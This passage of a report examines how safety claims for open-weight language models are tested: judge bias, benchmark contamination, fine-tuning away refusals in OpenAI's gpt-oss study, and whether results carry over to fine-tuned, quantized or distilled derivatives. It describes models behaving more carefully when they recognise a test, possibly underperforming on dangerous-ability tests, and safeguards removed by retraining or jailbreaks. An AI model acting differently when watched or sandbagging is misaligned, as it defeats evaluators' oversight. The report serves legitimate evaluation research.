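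A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate them from a sample of answers labelled by both people and the judge. In this example, subtracting 3 points from the reported rate and dividing by 0.87 gives the true rate. The estimated error rates are uncertain, so the corrected score needs an interval that accounts for that uncertainty.

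A judge that treats the two models differently can report a difference where none exists. Suppose both models really give harmful answers 5% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of Heron 1's harmless answers and only 1% of Heron 2's, perhaps because Heron 2 writes more politely. The judge would then report harmful answer rates of about 7.4% for Heron 1 and 5.5% for Heron 2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied. It recommends that evaluators report the judge's error rates and justify any assumption that those rates are the same for every model.

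### Test data in the training data

An outsider can repeat a test exactly, get the same score and still be misled about the model's safety. One cause is contamination, where a benchmark's questions end up in the model's training data. This can happen unintentionally, for example if a developer builds its refusal training from a public collection that shares requests with the benchmark.

Suppose the 400 test requests were in Heron 2's training data, each paired with a refusal. Heron 2 might refuse 97% of them but only 85% of newly written requests about the same crimes. Anyone who reran the original test would confirm the 97%. To find the problem, a tester would have to write new requests of the same kind and compare the rates. A large gap suggests contamination, though the new requests may just be harder to recognise as harmful.

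Training on test data can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model trained on the questions and answers of a dangerous-knowledge test will score higher on it. Some benchmark files also contain harmful answers. Chu and colleagues found 940 successful jailbreak responses in the public files of JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark. A developer that collected those files carelessly could train its model on answers the model should refuse to give.

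Readers can rarely check whether the training data contains test questions, because most developers of open-weight models don't publish that data. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers check for contamination and track how long their questions remain valid. Benchmark makers can also keep their questions secret. In August 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The public can't repeat a secret test, so a developer could report results on both a public set and a private one held by an outside organisation.

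### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when a request looks like part of a test. Benchmark requests are often short and blunt, with no sign of who is asking or why. Tests of agents are often set in fictional companies where an opportunity for wrongdoing appears implausibly early. If safety training included many such situations, the model may have learned to be more careful when it detects those features than in ordinary use. Some models write in their step-by-step reasoning that a situation is probably a test.

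To check whether a model answers differently when it recognises a test, a tester could place the same harmful requests in realistic conversations, with a plausible user and some harmless messages first. If Heron 2's rate of harmful answers then rose from 3% to 9%, test recognition could explain the change, but the added background may also have made the requests seem more legitimate. The tester could separate the two explanations by rerunning the realistic conversations with a note that they belong to a safety test. If the rate falls back towards 3%, the model's behaviour does depend on signs of a test in the conversation.

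Testers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, as the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI does in its third-party tests. Finding none is only weak reassurance, since a model can respond to the signs of a test without mentioning them. Test recognition can also affect tests of dangerous abilities, where a model might answer worse than it could because the questions resemble an evaluation. With open weights, researchers can look for the internal activity that accompanies test recognition, suppress it and see whether the score changes.

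## Testing what happens when the weights are modified

People who download an open model can retrain it, after which it may behave very differently. One of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss-120b consists of detailed questions about how to create a biological threat. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. OpenAI staff then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

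*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment and explains the reason for it. Developers of earlier open models, including Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests. That rate measures the model only as released, and an attacker has no reason to leave the weights unchanged.

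gpt-oss-120b refused well by ordinary standards. On OpenAI's standard set of forbidden requests, at least 96.7% of its answers in every category were free of unsafe content. On a harder set of longer conversations, the figure ranged from 69% to 97% across categories. Further training brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities.

The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers there and at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, could defeat the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Some researchers have designed training methods that make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attacked the resulting models, the best withstood several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Even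 if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome its safeguards. Major developers had not adopted such methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for the released weights of Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick or Grok 1.

A refusal score is still useful to someone who plans to run the model unchanged, such as a company building a homework helper, but it is very weak evidence of what a determined person could get from the model.

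### Removing the filters and changing the weights

An unguarded test leaves out only a hosted service's filters, so it shows what anyone who downloads the model gets with no effort or skill. A modified-weights test examines the model after its weights have been changed, either only to remove refusals or also to train it to be better at something dangerous.

Results for the invented Heron 2 might look like this, on a biology test where experts score 50%:

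| Version tested | Harmful requests refused | Biology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service with filters | 99% | 1% |
| Published weights, no filters | 97% | 2% |
| After training to remove refusals | 4% | 31% |
| After further training in biology | 4% | 38% |

The filters make little difference here, since Heron 2 refuses nearly everything even without them. The biology score in the first two rows is low mostly because the model refuses to answer, and removing the refusals raises the score to 31%. Extra training adds only seven points, which leaves the model below the experts. A developer could use the last row to argue that Heron 2 lacks a dangerous ability. If the score in that row had been 70%, the model's safety would have depended entirely on refusals that a downloader could remove.

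For some models, the unguarded test already reveals the problem. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the safety non-profit SaferAI. Yet Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which documents a rival open model, lists GLM-5.2 at 98.5% on StrongREJECT, a common refusal test. Many dual-use tasks have legitimate purposes, so refusing none of them need not be a fault, but a reader who knew only the StrongREJECT score would not have expected it.

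SaferAI had the opposite difficulty with Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model that refused so consistently that the testers could not finish the hacking benchmark. Refusals can prevent testers from measuring a model's ability, but with open weights, testers can remove the refusals first, as an attacker would.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI staff played the attacker, using the company's most effective training methods. They trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking. They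 did not train a copy for AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the company's "High" level there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

For comparison, they tested three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used jailbreaks to get past these models' refusals but did not retrain them. They also tested OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

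The biology-trained copy of gpt-oss did as follows on OpenAI's four main tests:

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Against that baseline | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Information on each stage of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Tacit knowledge | Things known mainly to people who work in the field | 80% | Below | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
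| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Lower | Clearly above |

These figures indicate that the altered model could answer written questions about biological threats, but was worse than good experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to test that skill with 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. The comparison with the open models is less reassuring on this test than on the others, because gpt-oss beat them even before the extra training.

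OpenAI's two documents differ on whether the altered gpt-oss or o3 scored higher on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss one point ahead, while o3 comes first in the model card. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of the model and warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with the card's, which come from the released version. A one-point difference would hardly matter, since some of the tests had margins of error several points wide.

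SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On four of its benchmarks, the altered gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also tried the model by hand and on longer design tasks, and found it less reliable and less thorough than o3 overall. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include. OpenAI ran its own comparison and found them competitive with gpt-oss. The finding that gpt-oss had little lead over the best open models therefore comes from OpenAI, while the outside tests showed a small lead over the best open model available when they began.

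The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The altered copy scored slightly higher on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and its score in the model card is still three points below o3's. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for weaknesses might make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated computer networks, and no model broke into any of them unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

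Wallace and colleagues also checked whether filtering the training data had helped. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss on about half as much biology-related material as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The team used the same method to train both models to stop refusing, then compared them. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the reduction had made no visible difference.

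### What the worst case left out

Wallace and colleagues list several ways their worst-case test may have fallen short. The training sets were small and had gaps, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools were simple, and others have obtained better results by having several copies of a model share the work. The team also did not try training the model on much more text, which could restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

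Fine-tuning is only one way to change a model. Casper and colleagues list others, including merging models, removing some of the weights and storing the weights at lower precision. There is no standard method yet for choosing which changes to test, and results can depend heavily on the training settings. Two published toolkits let developers test a model under several kinds of change, but neither covers them all.

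Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's experiment because the company did not release the altered models and described the training only in outline to avoid helping attackers. Withholding this material is reasonable, but readers have to rely on the scores OpenAI reported and on the few outsiders who saw more.

### The outside review

Those outsiders were SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Before the release, they received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and results from an earlier trial on o4-mini. They could also question the research team for an hour. According to OpenAI, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

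METR (2025) published its own account in October, showing how the review improved the study. At METR's request, OpenAI trained the biology copy on tasks closer to ProtocolQA and separately reported how often a model failed because it refused and how often because it lacked the ability. OpenAI also replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' abilities, and retested all the models. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted, but METR's table totals eight, perhaps because METR considers one only partly addressed.

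METR had asked for clear criteria for "High", such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, based on test results, threat models, available safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were or why it had chosen them.

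The review was also narrow in scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days and that were relevant to catastrophic risk. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. Readers can therefore infer from "reviewed by METR" that competent outsiders examined the method, but not that they thought gpt-oss was safe to release.

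### From test results to a decision

OpenAI defended the release with one argument about how dangerous the model was on its own and another about how much it added to what people could already download.

The first argument is that the altered gpt-oss was below High because it was mostly weaker than o3, which was also below High. For biology, High means that a model could help novices create known biological threats in ways they otherwise couldn't. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached that level.

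The comparison with o3 is well supported, but it left OpenAI little margin below the High threshold. METR describes o3 as close to that threshold, with scores above the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI had used for it. The exception was ProtocolQA, so much depended on one test of 108 questions. OpenAI had also just treated another of its models, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. Because OpenAI had not published its thresholds, nobody outside the company could tell how far below High gpt-oss was.

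The same High threshold may not suit both hosted and open-weight releases. A hosted model slightly below High might still help some attackers, but its developer can watch for them and add protections. OpenAI gave up that option when it released gpt-oss, which is a reason to require a wider margin. Because of this loss of control, Wallace and colleagues instead gave more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases to the second argument, which compares the model with existing ones.

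From that comparison, the researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available but did not significantly advance the frontier. They presented this as only part of the case for release, writing that their findings "contributed to" OpenAI's decision. Someone could accept all the study's results and still object to the release, because the tests didn't measure the benefits of an open model or how much extra risk those benefits would justify.

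### How Thinking Machines supported Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a large open model that accepts text, images and sound, on 15 July 2026, and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, two weeks later. It then published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which describes how it had assessed both using internal tests, outside testers and a fine-tuning study meant to draw out the models' worst-case abilities.

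The internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and whether the model could apply it in realistic settings, ordinary misuse, and harmful requests in 17 languages paired with harmless lookalikes. Thinking Machines found the results in line with those of other open models. Four organisations also had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
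- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised a test.

This outside testing covered a wider range than the external work OpenAI had described for gpt-oss, which focused on biology and on the method of the worst-case study.

The refusal scores in Inkling's model card describe the model before anyone modifies its weights. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of harmful requests and similar harmless ones, Inkling scored 78.0% on the harmful set, higher than any of the five open models listed with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. Inkling also scored 95.9% on the harmless set, so it was not simply refusing everything. It scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, but that test barely separates the models in the table, which all scored between 98.0% and 99.8%.

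Thinking Machines reports on the card that it also tested versions of Inkling for dangerous abilities with their refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. The card gives the company's conclusion that Inkling did not present a risk of "material uplift" beyond what open models already offered, but no scores for these versions. OpenAI, by contrast, published its altered copies' scores on each test. The card's description fits the third row of the Heron table better than the fourth, since suppressing refusals does not teach a model anything new.

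Thinking Machines disclosed that Inkling still sometimes complies when a user presents a harmful request as role-play or words it indirectly. The company recommends that developers who build on the model add a filter such as Llama Guard.

### The argument from added risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each argued that their release added little to the risk from models people could already download. This is a sensible way to think about harm, since a model can hardly be what makes an attack possible if nobody needs it for that attack, but the argument holds only if the right things are compared.

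Benchmark scores may miss what makes a model useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only scores, and that models might also differ in how easily people can run or fine-tune them. Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising and using it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

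A release that matches an existing model's scores on much less hardware could put the same ability within reach of many more people. The compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 GB of GPU memory. The equivalent version of Inkling-Small needs 180 GB, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), yet it scores slightly higher on tests of graduate-level science and software repair. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

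Comparing a new model with each rival's overall record may also be misleading, because an attacker can use different models for different steps. OpenAI found that no open model was best at everything in biology, and that gpt-oss led on some tests. If gpt-oss is the best available model for finding out why an experiment failed, it adds to what a person stuck at that stage can do, even if other models are better at planning.

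Some differences in how OpenAI tested the models exaggerated the risk added by gpt-oss. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the other open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do by retraining those. This strengthens its conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk.

#### When each release raises the baseline

A more serious objection concerns what happens over many releases. Suppose developers agree that a new model adds little risk if it beats the best existing open model by no more than $d$ points on some dangerous-ability test. If the best model now scores $C_0$, then after $n$ such releases the best score could be as high as

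$$C_n = C_0 + nd$$

If each release can beat the previous best open model by 3 points, ten releases could raise the top score from 35% to 65%. If experts score 50%, open models would go from well below expert level to well above it, even though each developer truthfully said that its own release changed little. The margin of error on these tests can be several points, so people might not notice the individual steps.

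The baseline changed while OpenAI was assessing gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that gpt-oss had a small lead. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and the lead mostly disappeared even though gpt-oss had not changed. Thinking Machines also compared Inkling-Small's risk with that of open-weight models already available, which by then included its own Inkling, released fifteen days earlier. Inkling-Small might have passed against the older models too, but a developer that releases often can raise the baseline for its own later models.

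Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem and wrote that developers should consider absolute as well as added risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually bring open models to High or beyond. This is the best reply to the objection, and OpenAI followed it by testing gpt-oss against its High threshold. A fixed limit of, say, 50% stops the drift in the formula because it stays the same however many models come close to it. But outsiders cannot hold a developer to a limit that only the developer knows, which is why METR's unanswered question matters so much here. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for common standards with clear thresholds for open release.

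Defenders of open models can also reply that withholding a model does not lower the risk from models already released. If Kimi K2 is already on thousands of computers, OpenAI cannot make anyone safer by withholding an equally capable model, and doing so would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool. This argument holds for a single decision, but if every developer applies it, the least careful one sets the limit for everyone else.

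The two arguments can lead to different decisions once some open model passes the threshold. A second developer with an equally dangerous model could then truthfully say that releasing it adds little risk, while a fixed limit would still forbid the release. Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines had to choose between the arguments. OpenAI judged its model acceptable under both, and Thinking Machines wrote that its models were not the most capable at the frontier, so added risk was the main question. Wallace and colleagues expected the choice to become harder, since even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

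Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, such as a monitored service first, then hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model too risky to release today might become acceptable later, once defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. This would change what the baseline means, because a developer would have to show that defences had improved, not just that rivals had caught up.

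### How few developers report such tests

Added-risk comparisons would be more convincing if the baseline models had undergone the same tests, but as far as their documents show, most had not. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports and model cards for 16 open models or model families. For the ten language models, they took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released such models in 2025, and chose the most-downloaded model from each. The other six generate images or video, and earlier researchers had identified them as common tools for making deepfakes.

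The study recorded whether each model's developer mentioned five kinds of safeguard, and at what length. Eight of the 16 documents mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing the model after tampering with it. No developer mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or ways to trace later copies of it.

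Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and that they did not judge the quality of what developers reported. The models with no reported tampering test include DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, which come from families that OpenAI used in its baseline. So when OpenAI called gpt-oss little more dangerous than existing open models, it was comparing gpt-oss with models whose developers had published no tampering tests.

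The gap is especially striking for image and video models, where modification is already causing harm. Casper and colleagues note that altered open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, yet none of the six developers' documents reported a test for harm from modification.

Casper and colleagues warn that judging developers only on the released version also gives them an incentive to add superficial safeguards. Easily removed refusals can produce an excellent score with very little work, while a developer who builds safeguards that are harder to remove gets no credit for doing so.

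A later review published by the research organisation RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), covered a larger set of 37 open-weight model families released from 2025 to April 2026. It proposed evaluation approaches suited to the risks of open weights, including four labelled PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

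Despite that result, more than one family may have had a modified-weights test, because a developer could have run one and still missed another of the four criteria. The review is also not fully independent confirmation of the earlier one, since Casper worked on both. Both reviews predate Inkling, whose developer reported testing altered versions.

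## Whether safety claims carry over to derivative models

Many people alter open models for reasons other than removing safeguards, such as making a model write better Portuguese or fit on a laptop, and they upload the result for others to use. Someone who finds this derivative model may assume that the original developer's safety results still apply, although the developer tested a different set of weights.

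### How many models are derivatives

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no documented parent. Fewer than 40% were therefore known derivatives, but the true share is probably higher because uploaders can leave the parent out. According to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, the hub had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Uploaders added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

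There are four main kinds of derivative:

- Fine-tuned models, some of which uploaders publish only as adapters, small sets of extra weights that users load together with the parent.
- Merged models, which combine the weights of two or more models.
- Compressed models, usually made by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory needed to about a quarter.
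- Distilled models, which learn to imitate the outputs of another model, usually a larger one.

Merging needs no training at all. In one common method, the new weights are

$$W = B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B)$$

where $B$ is the base model, $W_i$ is a fine-tuned version of it, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much of that version's change to keep. Although this formula averages the weights, it doesn't average the behaviour. If one parent refuses 97% of harmful requests and the other refuses 5%, an equal mixture need not refuse 51%, and the uploader can find out only by testing it.

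Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 147 members over five generations. IBM's base model had 18 direct children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads across the hub were of models at least two steps from their original.

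### How the hub records a parent

An uploader can name the parent in the "base_model" field of the model card's header. Hugging Face turns this into a tag that links the two models and can show whether the new one is, for example, a fine-tune or a merge. The field is optional and Hugging Face does not verify it, as Bin Adil and Aamir point out. An empty field may therefore mean that the model is an original or that the uploader did not name its parent.

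The field for naming a parent model is often empty, even where derivatives are common. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026) collected 191,375 repositories in May 2026 by searching mainly for small and derived language models, and 53.5% named a parent. Some of the others may have been original small models, so this figure is not the share of derivatives that disclose their parent.

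When a derivative's parent model isn't recorded elsewhere, the card's text sometimes names it. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program searched for model names in the text of 2,055 cards for derivatives with known parents and found the right parent in 54.3% of them. Readers also need to know what the uploader did to the parent, since retraining and compression can affect safety differently. But in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for the type of change were empty.

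Outsiders can often identify a model's undeclared parent from its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's software compares small samples of two models' weights, which takes about two minutes for a medium-sized model. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test with eight candidates, the software correctly identified the parent of all 13 derivatives. It cannot show whether a derivative still refuses harmful requests.

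### One claim on three model cards

Suppose a model called Heron 2 refused 97% of 400 harmful requests in a repeatable test, and its card reports the score. A cooking website fine-tunes the model on recipe conversations and uploads the result as Heron 2 Kitchen. The website copies Heron 2's safety text into the new card, including the sentence "This model refuses 97% of harmful requests." A hobbyist then compresses Heron 2 Kitchen to run on phones and uploads it with a card that lists only file sizes and a link to Kitchen.

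A reader of Heron 2's page can infer that the published file refused 97% of those requests under the stated settings. The same sentence is unsupported on Kitchen's page, because "this model" now refers to Kitchen. A reader who notices that the website copied the sentence still learns something about the parent and might reasonably guess that Kitchen has kept some tendency to refuse, but has no basis for putting a number on it.

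The hobbyist's card makes no safety claim, so it is less misleading than the website's. But a reader who follows the link will find the 97% figure and may apply it to the phone version. Even if compression changed nothing, the phone version would behave like Kitchen, which nobody has tested. If the hobbyist had compressed Heron 2 directly, the 97% figure would be a better guide, though still not a test result for the compressed file.

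Documentation is often lost along a chain like this. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was roughly twice as long as its child's on average, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording indicated they were automatically generated. They measured whole cards, so the figures don't show how often safety text in particular disappears or gets copied.

Restrictions on use can also disappear in derivative models. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms. Yet Laufer and colleagues found that when a Gemma derivative had a different licence from its parent, the new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such restrictions.

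### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

Researchers have known since 2023 that training on harmless examples can make a model less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes early experiments in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average. Other researchers later found that training Llama-2-7b-Chat on school math problems also weakened its safeguards.

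One likely reason is that such collections consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so the model gets much practice at complying and hardly any at refusing. *SafeTune* (2026) gives a more technical explanation: refusals depend on a small part of the space of possible weight changes, and training for other tasks overwrites it. One study described in the 2025 paper also found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting did the most damage, which an uploader choosing data for a cooking assistant would be unlikely to expect.

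Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical models with the general models they came from. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their parent models, while UltraMedical was consistently safer. For MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size. Overall, medical training did not significantly improve safety.

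Weaknesses can also pass from a parent model to its fine-tuned child. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) tested models that sort text into categories on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Of the altered inputs that fooled a parent, 71.3% also fooled its child. Fine-tuning raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 12.6% for models based on BERT, an older and widely used language model, but lowered it for models based on Electra, a similar design. These classifiers don't refuse requests, so the figures can't be applied to chatbots.

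The effect depends on the parent model, the data and the training, so a reader cannot correct an inherited score by subtracting a standard amount. For example, Kitchen might refuse 95% of harmful requests, or it might refuse 60%.

### What compression does to safety

Compression often changes safety scores less than these fine-tuning results might suggest, with some large exceptions. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) measured the share of safe answers to harmful English requests before and after compression by two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ.

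| Model | Original | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 92.9% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.3% | 80.6% | 78.7% |

Gemma's safety hardly changed. Llama became somewhat less safe, but its results had a standard deviation of about three points, so chance could account for much of the difference.

A second set of results shows that quantization's effect on refusals varies by format. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites an audit by Kadadekar in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in copies that used AWQ, GPTQ or compression to 2 or 3 bits. No copy in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, changed by more than 3 points. A model card that says only "quantized" could describe a copy from either group.

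Some compression methods also use sample text to adjust the model. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that the choice of text can strongly affect safety. Some of its samples came from material designed to provoke harmful answers, so its results include cases worse than a careful uploader would normally produce.

The 2026 paper on 4-bit compression cites work in which compressed models answered some questions differently from the originals, although their overall accuracy was the same. Refusals could change in the same way. Heron 2 complied with 12 of the 400 harmful requests. A compressed copy could also comply with 12, including five that the original had refused. Filters written for the original 12 would miss those five, even though both versions refused 97% of the requests.

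### Models trained on another model's outputs

A reader who knows the parent of a fine-tuned or compressed model can at least look up the parent's safety tests. When a model was trained on another model's outputs, the reader often cannot tell which model was the teacher. Chae and colleagues describe this as the "hidden heritage" problem. The teacher may have generated training examples, provided preferred answers or scored the student's attempts, and any of these can affect what the student refuses.

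The parent field is an unreliable guide to which teacher a model was distilled from. DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, for example, are Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's answers, so a reader who traced only the weights would find Qwen or Llama and miss R1. The derivatives that Laufer and colleagues mapped from the hub's records were fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies and merges. Bin Adil and Aamir's software could not find the teacher either, because distillation leaves no trace of it that a comparison of weights could detect.

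Inspecting the training data may not show whether safety claims carry over to a derivative model. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work in which behavioural traits passed from one model to another through training data that seemed unrelated to those traits. A developer who trains a model on the outputs of a teacher model could remove every conversation about crime and still pass on some of the teacher's traits.

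A direct test of the student is valid whichever teacher it learned from, because it measures what the student does. Knowing the teacher helps with questions that the test did not cover. If someone discovers that the teacher gives dangerous advice about medicines, people using its students should check for the same fault, but they first need to know that their model learned from that teacher. If the teacher was trained on a safety benchmark's requests, its student could also do unusually well on that benchmark, even if the student's developer never saw the requests.

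Some developers may not know all the sources of their training data, because text collected from the internet includes other models' outputs. A developer who deliberately generated training data with a particular model does not have this excuse, since they can name that model in one sentence without any testing.

### Who should test the new version

Uploaders are best placed to retest a derivative because they know what they changed and have both versions of the model, but they may lack the time or skill. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals or from organisations without a clear geographic base. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. The survey found that time pressure and technical complexity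 contributed to incomplete documentation. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's origins beyond its immediate parent. Most people who started from the phone version would therefore probably stop at Kitchen's card and not learn that the 97% there came from a test of Heron 2.

Most uploaders could still run a short refusal test. If Kitchen complied with 40 of the 400 requests, compared with Heron 2's 12, the increase would be 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 10.4. The website could detect an increase of that size in an afternoon, but it could not reliably detect a change of one point. *SafeTune* also warns that a single safety benchmark is an unreliable summary, and uploaders might prefer not to publish a bad result. Even so, Chae and colleagues would ask for at least a spot check after any fine-tuning in their proposed safety card.

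The original developer usually has more expertise but cannot see copies that people keep private, and could hardly keep up with the public ones. Alibaba would have to test around 200 new Qwen derivatives every day. The developer could help uploaders with far less effort by publishing the harmful requests it tests with, its judging instructions and its settings in a runnable form. It could also test a few common compressed formats and one or two ordinary fine-tunes before release. That would take much less work than OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss and would give users some idea of how easily the refusals weaken by accident.

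The hub has access to every public upload, but there are many to test. Wu and colleagues' data include 733,656 repositories created between the start of September 2025 and the end of February 2026, or about 4,050 a day. If each took ten minutes on one processor, about 28 processors running continuously could test them all. A large company might be able to afford that, but the variation between models is a harder problem, which this estimate leaves out. Some models need many processors, others don't produce text, and many need different software. Casper and colleagues consider testing thousands of models an unsolved problem, and note that hubs already struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules.

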